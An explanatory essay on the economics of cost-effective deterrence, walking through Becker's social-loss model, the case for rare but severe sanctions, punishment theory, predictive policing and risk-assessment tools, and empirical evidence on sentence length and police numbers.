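# What goes wrong when enforcement systems optimize for cost-effective deterrence

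## What does it mean to optimize enforcement for cost-effective deterrence?

Police, inspectors, courts and prisons cost money, and penalties harm the people who bear them. In the economic theory of law enforcement, which the economist Gary Becker gave its modern form in 1968, catching and punishing offenders is a way to discourage offences, and the aim is to find the mix of enforcement effort and penalty that does so with the least expense and harm. Police forces and courts now use software to help decide where to patrol, whom to question and whom to release before trial, and the same questions about limiting expense and harm arise there.

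Suppose a city wants fewer illegally parked cars. It can hire enough attendants to catch one illegal parker in ten and fine each of them $100, or it can catch one in a thousand and fine each of them $10,000. Under either scheme, parking illegally costs a driver $10 on average. If drivers park illegally 100,000 times a year, the first scheme requires 10,000 tickets and the second requires 100. Both bring in $1 million in fines, so the second saves the city money only because it needs fewer attendants. Most people would still object to the second scheme, because a hundred drivers would each pay $10,000 for something that went unpunished the other 99,900 times.

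Deterrence means preventing offences through fear of a sanction, the penalty imposed on a person found liable, such as a fine or a prison term. The size of the sanction, *f*, is its severity. The probability of detection, *p*, is the chance that an offence leads to a sanction, which criminologists often call certainty. Multiplying the two gives the expected sanction, *pf*, which here is $10. A driver who would save $8 by parking illegally will pay for a garage instead, while a driver who would save $15 will park illegally. An expected sanction of $10 therefore leaves some illegal parking. An economist need not regard that as a failure, because stopping the last few offences may cost more than those offences do.

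In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that he began thinking about enforcement while driving to Columbia University, late to examine a student. He weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a parking lot, and parked on the street. As he walked from the car, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation, setting its inspections and fines by what it expected drivers like him to do. He then asked the student to work out the best behaviour for both offenders and police, which he had not yet done himself. Becker also pointed out in the lecture that a government can spend less on catching offenders and keep the expected punishment unchanged if it raises the punishment for those it convicts by enough.

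The idea is older than Becker. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace economic writing on enforcement to the eighteenth century, to Montesquieu, the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria and above all the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, after whom economists more or less dropped the subject until Becker. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham observed that the profit of an offence is usually more certain than the punishment and comes sooner, so the punishment must be larger to compensate. This already exchanges *f* for *p*, but Bentham was making up for a certainty that falls short. Becker, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, added the probability of detection to the things a government chooses. The city in the example could catch one parker in ten but chooses to catch one in a thousand because that is cheaper.

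### Objectives, constraints and proxies

To optimize is to choose the option that makes some stated measure, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that the chosen option must meet, even if violating it would improve the objective.

"Cost-effective deterrence" can refer to several problems. The city might hold the expected sanction at $10 and minimize what it spends on attendants, or it might fix the budget and get as much deterrence as it can. In *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 article reprinted in 1974, Becker sets a more ambitious problem. He adds together the net harm from offences, the cost of enforcement and the cost of punishment, calls the total the social loss, and looks for the *p* and *f* that minimize it. He also puts the problem as a question that he calls strange: how many offences should a society permit, and how many offenders should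 go unpunished?

A consideration affects the answer only if it appears in the objective or the constraints. Suppose the city council thinks a $10,000 parking fine is unfair and caps fines at $200. To keep the expected sanction at $10, attendants must now catch one parker in twenty, which means issuing 5,000 tickets a year instead of 100. If nobody includes the cap as a constraint, a planner who does the arithmetic correctly will choose the $10,000 fine.

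Measurement is another difficulty. The city knows how many tickets its attendants wrote but not how many cars park illegally, so if it judges attendants by tickets it is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Crime statistics have the same weakness. *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025) records a workshop that the US National Academies held in June 2024, where the legal scholar Rashida Richardson noted that crime data cover only the crimes that someone reports or the police identify. The criminologist Charlotte Gill explained that a programme that helped can look as though it made things worse, because residents who come to trust the police may report more crimes.

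### What punishment is for

Deterrence is one of several things punishment can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* distinguishes general deterrence, which discourages the public from offending, from specific deterrence, which discourages people who have already been punished and don't want to be punished again. Incapacitation prevents offences by making them physically difficult. A person in prison cannot burgle a house, even if the threat of prison deters no one. Rehabilitation aims to change offenders' motives so that they no longer want to offend. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, whether or not this prevents any offences.

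One prison term can serve all of these aims at once, which makes them easy to confuse. If burglary falls after judges lengthen sentences, the threat of prison may have deterred would-be burglars, or the most active ones may be locked up. The aims also fail in different ways. A threat deters only people who know about it and take it into account. Incapacitation reduces crime only if nobody replaces the offender, and the encyclopedia gives drug dealing as a case where somebody usually does.

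Philosophers also ask what could justify a state in doing any of this to its own citizens. Their answers fall into three groups.

Consequentialist theories justify punishment by the good it brings about, usually less crime. Bentham wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil", and a government may therefore inflict it only to prevent something worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) explains that the benefits must outweigh the costs, including those to prisoners' families and neighbourhoods, and that no less burdensome method would work as well. This limits severity, since any pain beyond what the aim requires is waste. Cost-effective deterrence is a narrow form of consequentialism, which can count many harms that an enforcement budget leaves out. The standard objection is that consequentialism would in principle approve of punishing an innocent person,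 or of punishing a guilty one savagely, if that cut crime efficiently. Many consequentialists reply that officials could never be trusted to recognize the rare case where this was for the best, and should act as if such punishments were simply wrong. Critics answer that the innocent person's safety would still depend on a calculation.

Retributivists hold that punishment is a fitting response to wrongdoing because the wrongdoer deserves it. Positive retributivists treat desert as a reason to punish, while negative retributivists treat it only as a limit, so that the state may not punish people who don't deserve it or punish anyone more than they deserve. Retributivists also disagree about where desert comes from. Some say that an offender takes an unfair advantage over everyone who obeys the law, and that punishment cancels it. Others say that punishment conveys the censure a crime merits,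 but they then have to explain why a formal conviction without a prison term would not convey it well enough. The most important retributivist idea for the parking schemes is proportionality, the requirement that a sanction match the seriousness of the offence and the offender's blame. The probability of detection plays no part in that judgement. A driver who blocks a bus lane does the same wrong whether the city catches one offender in ten or one in a thousand, so on this view a cut in the number of attendants is no reason to raise the fine.

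Mixed theories try to keep something of both. The best known is that of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that "what justifies punishment?" is several questions: why have the institution at all, whom may it punish, and how much? Hart justified the institution by the good it does, but limited whom it may punish and how much by principles that do not derive from that good. These principles forbid deliberately punishing the innocent or excessively punishing the guilty. In the vocabulary above, Hart's theory is an objective with constraints. Other mixed theories reverse the roles, or let legislatures set the range of sentences to reduce crime while judges choose within it by desert. Critics call such combinations ad hoc and point out that anyone who borrows a limit from retributivism must still explain what desert is.

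Parking is a favorable example for the economic view. Both encyclopedias follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating parking tickets as mere penalties, because they carry none of the condemnation that marks a criminal punishment. Someone who pays for a ticket loses money, and nobody thinks much the worse of them. A conviction for theft or assault also declares that the person did wrong. The arithmetic of *p* and *f* is the same for assault as for parking, but for assault it leaves out this condemnation, because it counts only money and prison days.

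### The AI systems and the decisions they feed

Four kinds of system matter here. They differ in what they predict and in who acts on the prediction.

Place-based forecasts estimate where and when crime is likely. The law professor Andrew Ferguson described several early ones in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). One adapted a method from earthquake research, assuming that a burglary tends to set off others nearby soon afterwards. It used the type, time and place of past incidents to map squares 500 feet on a side with a raised risk of a particular crime, and departments advised officers to patrol those squares or leave a police car there. Another program also used the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. A third looked for physical features that attract crime, such as petrol stations open late at night. Police use all these forecasts to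 decide where to send patrols. The forecasts at first dealt mainly with burglary and theft, and Ferguson knew of none for fraud or other white-collar crime.

Scores for individuals estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime or, in some versions, to be the victim of one. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes how the Los Angeles police scored people. A person received five points each for a violent crime on their record, documented gang membership, a past arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. This produced more names than officers could use, so the department added a point for every police contact and ranked the list. Officers had instructions to find, stop and interview the people at the top. In Chicago the police drew on research into how gun violence spreads through social networks, and sent officers, sometimes with social workers,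 to visit the people who ranked highest. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police told the workshop that departments using such scores punitively aim to deter or incapacitate people through home visits, surveillance, more arrests or heavier charges. These programmes still exist, though they are much rarer than place-based ones. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

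Face matching helps investigators identify suspects after an offence. The software compares a face in, for example, a shop's camera footage with a database of photographs and returns the closest candidates, and an investigator decides whether to pursue any of them. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, summarizes a 2013 RAND Corporation guide that lists four categories of prediction: where crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a crime already recorded. Face matching fits the last category, which R Street calls an investigative aid more than a forecast. In the theory's terms, it is a cheap way to raise *p*, as long as the match is correct.

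Risk assessments are statistical scores for a person's chance of reoffending, being rearrested or missing a court date. Judges and other officials consult them when they set bail, pass sentence or consider probation and parole. John Hollywood of RAND suggested at the workshop that they cause less alarm than police scores because courts have to make these decisions anyway and can present the score as a route to lighter treatment. Risk assessments are only loosely connected with deterrence. A judge who detains a defendant because of a high score prevents offences mainly by incapacitation, and a high chance of reoffending does not show whether a harsher threat would deter that person.

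Police now use a lot of AI that fits none of these descriptions. Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) reports that US departments increasingly rely on it to draft reports and sift evidence. Agencies have largely stopped using the phrase "predictive policing", according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), but they still do the forecasting under other names.

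### Who does the optimizing

Most of these systems predict something, such as a burglary in a given square or a missed court date, and their designers judge them by how often the prediction comes true. Few are programmed to minimize the cost of deterrence. Cost-effectiveness becomes a consideration when people act on the predictions. A police commander with twelve cars and four hundred squares on the map sends the cars to the twelve squares with the highest forecasts, because that looks like the best use of the cars. This rule is an optimization, even if nobody has written it down as one. It assumes that a police car would prevent the most crime in the squares where the most crime is expected, which the forecast alone does not show.

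The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh uses the term "handoff problem" for this step, in which it is unclear what the officer should do with the software's result. Two departments can use the same map quite differently. In Newark, New Jersey, a project run with residents used a risk map that showed gun violence concentrated around the city's bodegas, or corner shops. Residents interviewed the owners and customers, and the project put up street lighting. The software did not determine this choice of lighting over patrols. Certain violent crimes fell, though that does not prove the lighting was the cause.

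A complaint about one of these systems should specify whether the fault lies in the prediction or in how the police respond to it. Better data might fix a prediction that misrepresents where crime happens. But if the forecast is sound and a department responds by stopping everyone who walks through the predicted area, better data will only help it stop people more efficiently. Whichever fault critics allege, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argues, they should compare an algorithm with what the police would otherwise be doing. Police departments made forecasts long before they had software, usually by having a sergeant send extra officers wherever he thought trouble was likely, and nobody could inspect the sergeant's reasons.

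## Why does the theory recommend severe punishments that are rarely imposed?

As the parking example showed, a city can save money by hiring fewer attendants and charging larger fines, without changing what illegal parking costs a driver on average. Becker's theory treats the choice of how many attendants to hire and how much to fine as a problem with a definite solution, which depends on what counts as a loss.

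### What Becker counts

Becker writes the social loss as

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

where *O* is the number of offences. A government cannot choose *O* directly. It chooses *p* and *f*, and people decide whether to offend in the light of them. Becker assumes that a person offends when doing so promises more than the best other use of their time and money. On this view criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

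*D*(*O*), the net harm from offences, is the harm to the rest of society, *H*(*O*), minus the gain to offenders, *G*(*O*). If a driver blocks a delivery bay, costs the shop $30 and saves $12, the net harm is $18. If the driver was rushing someone to hospital, the gain may be larger than the harm, in which case the offence reduces the social loss. Either amount can be hard to measure. In the official US figures Becker cites, the cost of a murder is the victim's lost earnings, and he points out that this omits the value society places on life itself.

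*C*(*p*, *O*) is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. It rises with the chance of detection, *p*, because raising that chance takes more police and court time, and with the number of offences, *O*, because more offences mean more cases. In 1965, American spending on police and courts for seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest.

The last term, *bpfO*, is the cost of punishment. *pO* of the *O* offences end in a sanction, and each sanction costs the offender *f*, which Becker expresses in money even for a prison term. The multiplier *b* converts the offender's loss into society's loss. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because the treasury receives what the offender loses. For prison, *b* is greater than one, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards. Suppose there are 1,000 burglaries, one in ten leads to a prison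 term, and each burglar would pay $30,000 to avoid it. If *b* is 1.5, each term costs society $45,000, and the 100 terms cost $4.5 million.

A prisoner's suffering therefore counts in Becker's theory. Becker thought *b* was especially large for juveniles in detention, and concluded that where punishment causes society such a large loss, the best policy has milder sanctions and more detection. He also argued that courts should use fines instead of prison whenever offenders can pay.

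### Trading detection for severity

Suppose offenders respond only to the expected sanction, *pf*. Economists call such people risk-neutral, meaning that a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 bothers them as much as a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000. Now suppose the government halves *p* and doubles *f*.

The expected sanction is the same as before, so the same people offend, and neither *O* nor the net harm *D*(*O*) changes. The cost of punishment, *bpfO*, is also the same, because half as many offenders each bear twice the sanction. If the sanction is prison, half as many burglars serve terms twice as long, and the prisons are as full as before. Only *C* changes. It falls because the government needs fewer police to catch half as many burglars, so the social loss is smaller.

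This argument does not depend on the starting values of *p* and *f*, so the government can repeat the step. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the loss is smallest when *p* is close to zero and *f* is high enough to keep the expected sanction at the level the government wants. He did not work out what happens when *f* reaches a limit. According to Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey, economists pointed out in 1979 that the argument implies raising the sanction to its upper bound, the maximal sanction. For a fine, this is everything the offender owns.

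The best fine does not depend on how much harm the offence does, as Shavell (2003) makes explicit in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*. If double parking does $10 of harm and drivers each have $10,000 in assets, the best fine is about $10,000, imposed on roughly one offender in a thousand. A more harmful offence would carry the same fine, but the police would put more effort into catching offenders.

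Becker thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished convicts severely. More police, judges and juries visibly cost money, while harsher sentences for the few who are convicted add no obvious expense to offset the savings from catching fewer people. He suggested that this can create steady political pressure to keep police budgets low and compensate with severe punishments.

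### A worked example

The argument so far shows that the sanction should be maximal, but not how much to spend on detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2000) answer this with a numerical example in *The Fairness of Sanctions*. They built it to study what happens when people care whether sanctions are fair, but they also solve the case where people don't, which gives the standard result.

Each person can commit an act that does $1,000 of harm. The gain from the act is spread evenly across people between $0 and $2,000, so half of them would gain more than the harm they caused. Everyone owns $10,000, and the sanction is a fine. If the government spends *e* dollars per person on enforcement, it catches offenders with probability *p* = 0.001*e*, so each extra $10 per person raises the chance of catching an offender by one percentage point.

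People offend if their gain is at least *pf*. At an expected sanction of $800, the 40 percent of people with gains below $800 obey the law and the other 60 percent offend. The government can produce that $800 in many ways:

| Sanction (*f*) | Probability of detection (*p*) | Enforcement spending per head | Share of population fined | Fines collected per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% | $800 | 48% | $480 |
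| $2,000 | 40% | $400 | 24% | $480 |
| $5,000 | 16% | $160 | 9.6% | $480 |
| $10,000 | 8% | $80 | 4.8% | $480 |

Every row has the same offences and the same revenue, but the bottom row costs a tenth as much as the top one, so *f* should be $10,000.

The next step is to find the best expected sanction, *x*. With *f* at $10,000, an expected sanction of *x* requires a detection probability of *x*/10,000, which costs *x*/10 dollars per person.

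The benefit side has two parts. Half the population gains between $1,000 and $2,000 from the act. These people offend at any *x* up to $1,000, and their gains exceed the harm by $500 on average, which is worth $250 per head of population. People with gains between *x* and $1,000 also offend, and they do more harm than they gain. They make up (1,000 − *x*)/2,000 of the population, and their net harm averages (1,000 − *x*)/2. Multiplying the two gives the loss they cause per head. Social welfare per head is therefore

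*W* = 250 − (1,000 − *x*)²/4,000 − *x*/10

Raising *x* by one dollar deters one person in 2,000, whose act would have done 1,000 − *x* dollars of net harm. The benefit is (1,000 − *x*)/2,000 per head, and the cost is 10 cents. The government should keep raising *x* until the two are equal:

(1,000 − *x*)/2,000 = 1/10, so *x* = 800

The solution is to spend $80 per head and set a sanction of $10,000 with an 8 percent probability of detection, for an expected sanction of $800.

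The expected sanction is $200 below the harm, so the best policy does not deter some people whose acts do more harm than good. Deterring them too would require an expected sanction of $1,000 and spending of $100 per head, which is $20 more than the best policy spends. The extra $20 would prevent net harm of only $10 per head, because the people it deters were gaining almost as much as the harm they caused. Welfare is $160 per head under the best policy, $150 with an expected sanction of $1,000, and zero with no enforcement.

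In the same example, nearly 5 in every 100 people lose everything they own to the sanction, and 4 of those 5 committed acts that did more good than harm by the example's own accounting. Their ruin adds nothing to the social loss, because a fine only moves money from one person to another and everyone in the example is risk-neutral.

### Whose gains count?

Many people, including the economist George Stigler, Becker's colleague at the University of Chicago, have found it odd to count an offender's gain as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), he asked what evidence there was that society puts a positive value on the enjoyment someone gets from murder, rape or arson. Society has declared such enjoyment illicit. A few offences may have side benefits, such as the heat that Stigler noted an arson gives neighbouring houses, but these are too rare and too small to put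 any useful limit on punishment.

Counting an offender's gains makes the most sense for acts that people sometimes have good reason to commit. Polinsky and Shavell mention a person who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. A theory that ignored this gain would recommend deterring a starving hiker as strongly as a vandal. Counting gains makes much less sense for assault, where few people would say that the attacker's pleasure offsets part of the victim's injury.

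Accepting Stigler's objection would not lead the theory to recommend milder punishment. Polinsky and Shavell reply that a government that ignored offenders' gains would want more deterrence, and possibly complete deterrence. In their numerical example, if gains count for nothing, every offence is a loss of $1,000. Each extra dollar of expected sanction then prevents 50 cents of harm per head and costs 10 cents, until the expected sanction reaches $2,000 and nobody offends. The sanction remains $10,000, but the probability of detection rises from 8 to 20 percent and spending rises from $80 to $200 per head.

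Stigler argued for limiting severity to preserve marginal deterrence. If a minor assault and a murder carry the same penalty, the penalty gives an attacker no reason to stop at assault.

### Offenders who like risk and offenders who dislike it

The maximal-sanction argument assumes that offenders are indifferent between a likely small sanction and an unlikely large one. Becker himself doubted this. Some people would rather face a 10 percent chance of two years in prison than a 20 percent chance of one year. When the government halves *p* and doubles *f*, offending becomes more attractive to them, *O* rises, and the extra harm can outweigh the saving on police. The loss is then generally smallest at moderate values of *p* and *f*.

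Becker inferred that offenders like risk, at least at the punishments then in force, because the certainty of punishment seemed to deter them more than its severity. Experienced judges commonly held this view of deterrence, and early estimates for American felonies usually supported it. The inference is indirect, because people might respond more to certainty for reasons other than a taste for risk.

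The effect of better police technology on punishment also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Becker found that when offenders are risk-loving, cheaper detection lowers the best punishment, *f*. He thought advances such as fingerprinting and "computer control" might explain why punishments had grown milder over time. When offenders are risk-neutral, cheaper detection does not lower the punishment. In the numerical example, halving the cost of detection raises the best probability from 8 to 9 percent, and the fine is still everything the offender owns.

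Most people dislike large financial risks, which also weakens the case for maximal fines. In an example from Shavell, offenders face a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine, and the government raises the fine to $10,000. If offenders dread the larger fine more than ten times as much, the government can cut the probability below 1 percent, perhaps to 0.1 percent, and deter them just as well. It saves more on enforcement than it would if offenders were risk-neutral. But average revenue per offender falls from $100 to $10, and taxpayers have to make up the difference. Offenders are no better off, because their dread of the larger fine offsets what they save on average. If the lost revenue exceeds the savings on enforcement, society is poorer. Shavell suggests that the best fine in such a case might be $300.

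Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, shows that offenders' dislike of risk can matter even for acts such as tax evasion, which society would like to stop altogether, and not only for offences that are sometimes worth committing. Stopping everyone usually costs too much, so some people still offend and bear the risk of the fine. In one of Kaplow's examples, the largest fine an offender could pay is about 11.9 units of wealth and the best fine is 9.84, which is still most of what the offender owns. Kaplow adds that dislike of risk is unlikely to explain very small fines, because raising a small fine slightly imposes almost no extra risk. A city that charges $50 for illegal parking probably has some other reason for not charging more.

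For prison, attitudes to risk have the opposite effects. Polinsky and Shavell show that if each additional year in prison is worse than the last, a small chance of a very long sentence deters so well that the government can save on prisons as well as police, and the maximal sentence is best. If instead the first year is the worst, because it brings most of the stigma or because people care less about the distant future, doubling the sentence does not double the threat. The government then cannot halve *p* without losing deterrence, and the best sentence may be well short of the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell consider this second case plausible. So for both fines and prison, realistic attitudes to risk can rule out the most extreme policy, but severity still saves on enforcement, which is the general reason to prefer it.

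Becker mentioned two more reasons *p* might not fall to zero. Juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, so severity can raise the cost of conviction. Society may also dislike treating the few offenders it catches so differently from the many it does not. Becker showed how to add this dislike to the social loss, using the spread of punishments relative to their average. This measure is 3 when the city catches one illegal parker in ten and about 32 when it catches one in a thousand. But he left this addition as a possibility and did not include it in his main formula.

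All these results assume that the government can choose *p* and keep to it. In an inspection game, inspectors instead decide whether to inspect based on how much offending they expect, and their decisions determine *p*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the standard result that the rate of offending depends on the costs of enforcement, not on the size of the penalty. A harsher penalty deters people at first, but inspectors then have less reason to inspect, and offending returns to its old level. The paper also shows that in finite populations, offending can instead die out from some starting points. The standard result still suggests that a government that raises penalties may lose the added deterrence if it lets inspections decline.

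### Proportionality and desert were never in the formula

None of the three terms of the social loss measures whether a sanction is proportionate or deserved, and Becker left this out deliberately. He wrote that if the aim were simply to make "the punishment fit the crime", a government could set *p* close to 1 and *f* equal to the harm. He rejected that policy because it ignores the costs of detection and punishment, and he wanted a criterion that went beyond "catchy phrases".

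Becker answers the objection that his criterion is narrow by arguing that it includes the older aims as special cases. If catching offenders costs nothing and all sanctions are fines, the best policy is to catch everyone and fine each offender an amount equal to the harm done by one more offence. At the margin, this fully compensates the victims, and the sanction rises with the harm, much as proportionality requires. But this result depends on free detection, because once detection costs money and offenders are risk-neutral, the best fine for double parking is the same as for any more serious offence.

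The theory gives even less of a place to what offenders deserve. Becker describes both fines and prison terms as the price of an offence, so the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail. He therefore proposes that courts should mainly assess harm and collect compensation. An act would count as criminal because the person could not pay for the harm, whatever the nature of the act. A retributivist would say that this misses the point of a criminal trial, which is to establish whether someone did wrong and how badly.

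### The case for economy

The formula addresses a real problem, whatever it leaves out. Stigler observed that a government with enough police could identify almost every speeding car. No government does, because the money has other uses, so he concluded that a society should aim for the degree of compliance it can afford. The last dollar spent on enforcement should do as much good as it would elsewhere.

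In the numerical example, a town of 100,000 people would save $32 million by raising its sanction from $2,000 to $10,000 while keeping deterrence the same. Spending that money on ambulances or safer roads would save some lives. The people saved would never know it, and they are easy to forget when the argument is about a driver with a ruinous fine. Less detection can also mean less intrusion, since roadside checks and tax audits take up the time of people who have done nothing wrong. Stigler complained that agencies do not fully take this burden into account.

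A government can follow this advice with sanctions far below the maximum. In 2005 Polinsky and Shavell noted that most American parking fines were under $50, and that the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20 percent of the amount unpaid. Doubling fines like these and cutting enforcement to match would save money without ruining anyone. They also thought that deterrence was often too weak. The tax authorities audited 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995, so a dollar of underpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. Based on figures from the 1980s, the expected fine for drunk driving was about a quarter of the expected harm. Where deterrence is too weak, higher fines would both save money and protect potential victims.

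The case for raising fines is strongest for moderate increases in low fines. It weakens as fines grow, because the savings shrink while the burden on each offender does not. In the numerical example, raising the fine from $1,000 to $2,000 saves $400 per head, while raising it from $5,000 to $10,000 saves $80.

### Three objectives that look alike

Much of the case for economy in enforcement applies only to an agency that minimizes Becker's social loss, which few agencies try to do. An agency's accounts show its budget and the number of offenders it catches, but not the suffering of the people it punishes. In practice, "cost-effective" enforcement often means pursuing one of two simpler objectives.

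One approach is to minimize the enforcement budget, *C*, while holding the number of offences, *O*, to a target. The target settles how much offending to allow, so nobody has to weigh harms against gains. This approach leaves out the term *bpfO*, which contains the suffering and cost of punishment.

Suppose a 20 percent chance of one year in prison deters burglars as well as a 10 percent chance of three years, because they care less about the later years. Under either policy there are 1,000 burglaries. The first policy sends 200 people to prison for a total of 200 years, and the second sends 100 people for a total of 300 years. A police department that minimizes its own budget will choose the second, which needs about half the detective work. Becker's social loss also includes the burden of the extra hundred years on prisoners and on the taxpayers who support them, so it may well be lower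 under the first policy.

The same split appears when software screens people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm, such as a lender, that uses an automated score to accept or reject applicants and checks some of them for false claims. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught. A firm that ignores the harm to honest applicants it wrongly accuses chooses the harshest penalty allowed and checks few applicants. A planner who counts that harm deters the same cheating with more checks and a lower penalty.

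The other simple objective is to catch as many offenders as possible for each dollar. This leaves out deterrence, because an offence that never happens cannot be detected. An agency that deters people therefore has fewer offenders to catch.

In the numerical example, each $1,000 of enforcement spending catches one offender if everybody offends, and an average of 0.6 offenders if 60 percent do. An agency that wanted the most detections per dollar would therefore do best with a fine too small to deter anyone. Agencies seldom set their own fines, but the same conflict between detections per dollar and deterrence arises when they choose whom to inspect and how.

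*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax authority that audits certain reports of business profits just often enough that nobody gains by lying. The audited reports are therefore truthful, so the audits have a hit rate of zero and bring in no penalties, even though the policy is optimal. A manager who judged the audits only by their hit rate would cancel them, and taxpayers would start to lie.

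Public transport operators face a similar choice when they decide whether ticket inspectors should wear uniforms. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains that uniformed inspectors make detection seem more likely, which should discourage people from travelling without a ticket. But passengers can spot and avoid them, so inspectors in plain clothes are more likely to catch fare evaders. An operator that rewards inspectors for the number of evaders they catch will push them towards plain clothes, whether or not this leads more passengers to pay.

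Stigler saw the same tendency in American regulators, who would look for "numerous, easy cases" to improve their records. The Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants for false labels on furs and textiles, settled 213 cases, and spent $1,272,000 plus overheads. These figures do not show whether it should have inspected twice as many plants or half as many. Stigler wanted agencies to minimize the sum of the damage from offences and the cost of enforcement, which would lead them to pursue frequent offenders and those who do the most damage. He thought the Secret Service could already do this for counterfeit money, because it knew how much the public lost, which was about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967. The Service should ask whether one more dollar of enforcement, net of any fines collected, would reduce that loss by a dollar.

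## Do people respond to punishment as the theory assumes?

The argument for severe and rare sanctions assumes that doubling the sanction deters people as much as doubling their chance of getting caught. The measured effects are far from equal. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews about twenty years of economic research and finds considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it falls when sanctions become more severe.

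### Longer sentences

The deterrent effect of longer sentences is hard to measure. Legislatures often lengthen sentences because crime is rising, so a simple comparison can make severity look useless or even harmful. Any fall in crime may also come from incapacitation rather than deterrence. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin picks out five studies that he thinks overcome these problems.

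Two studies examined whether the threat of much longer prison terms deters crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time served, but those with two strikes had about 20 percent fewer arrests. The threat therefore deterred crime, though the cost of the extra prison years probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme called Project Exile sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond with cities that had had similar homicide trends, and compared adults with juveniles within Richmond. They found no deterrent effect.

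Two more studies test whether young people commit fewer crimes once they are old enough to be punished as adults. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 in Florida and found almost none. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey in which young men estimated their chance of going to jail for stealing a car. Their estimates rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

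David Weisburd and colleagues got a different result in the fifth study. They randomly assigned people who owed court fines to different collection methods, and found that an imminent threat of even a short time in jail persuaded many to pay. Nagin concludes that severity has diminishing returns, so the first weeks of jail deter a good deal but adding five years to a twenty-year term deters very little.

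Some evidence points the other way. Italy released prisoners early on the condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one, so prisoners with more time left faced a harsher threat. According to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, researchers found that each 10 percent increase in the prospective sentence led to 7.4 percent fewer convictions, a large effect. Coefficient Giving also points out that the prisoners with more time left had spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons. They may have reoffended less because prison had done them less damage.

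Most of this research is about prison terms that were already long. It is strong evidence against the maximal sanction, because under the theory, *f* keeps rising into the range where an increase deters least. It does not show that a city would be wrong to double a $50 parking fine.

### More police

The best evidence on the certainty of punishment comes from sudden changes in policing made for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. According to an account that Nagin cites, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which is less affected by visible policing, changed less. In Washington, D.C., whenever the terrorism alert level rose, the authorities put more police around the National Mall, about 50 percent more according to anecdotal reports, and crime there fell.

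In *Swift and Certain Punishment*, an essay for the US think tank the Niskanen Center, Hahn (2025) reports that a 10 percent increase in the number of police on the street reduces crime by 5 to 10 percent, while a 10 percent increase in imprisonment reduces it by 1 to 2 percent. Hahn estimates that an officer costs about twice as much as a prison place, but still favours more police over more imprisonment.

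Not everyone agrees that the number of police matters. The University of Cincinnati's *To Hire or Not to Hire* (2016) describes a review that covered more than 60 studies published from 1970 to 2014 and concluded that a city would do far better to change its policing strategy than to hire more officers. The risk in pooling so many older studies is that some may ignore the fact that cities hire police when they expect more crime, and so underestimate what police achieve. The Danish and Washington cases avoid this problem.

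Policing also does harm that crime rates don't measure. UCLA Luskin's *Weisburst on impact of expanding police forces* summarizes Emily Weisburst and co-authors' study of 242 American cities over 38 years. Hiring 10 to 17 more officers prevented about one homicide a year, and the reduction per capita was twice as large for Black victims. But each extra officer also led to 7 to 22 more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession and liquor violations. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 70 and 374 minor arrests for each homicide prevented.

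Where officers go matters as well. Crime is heavily concentrated. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose some of these "hot spots" to receive about twice as much patrol as the others, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* (2026), an analysis first published in 2020, reports an average reduction of 16 percent across many such studies. Nagin reports no sign that crime moved to neighbouring streets, and in some studies it fell there too.

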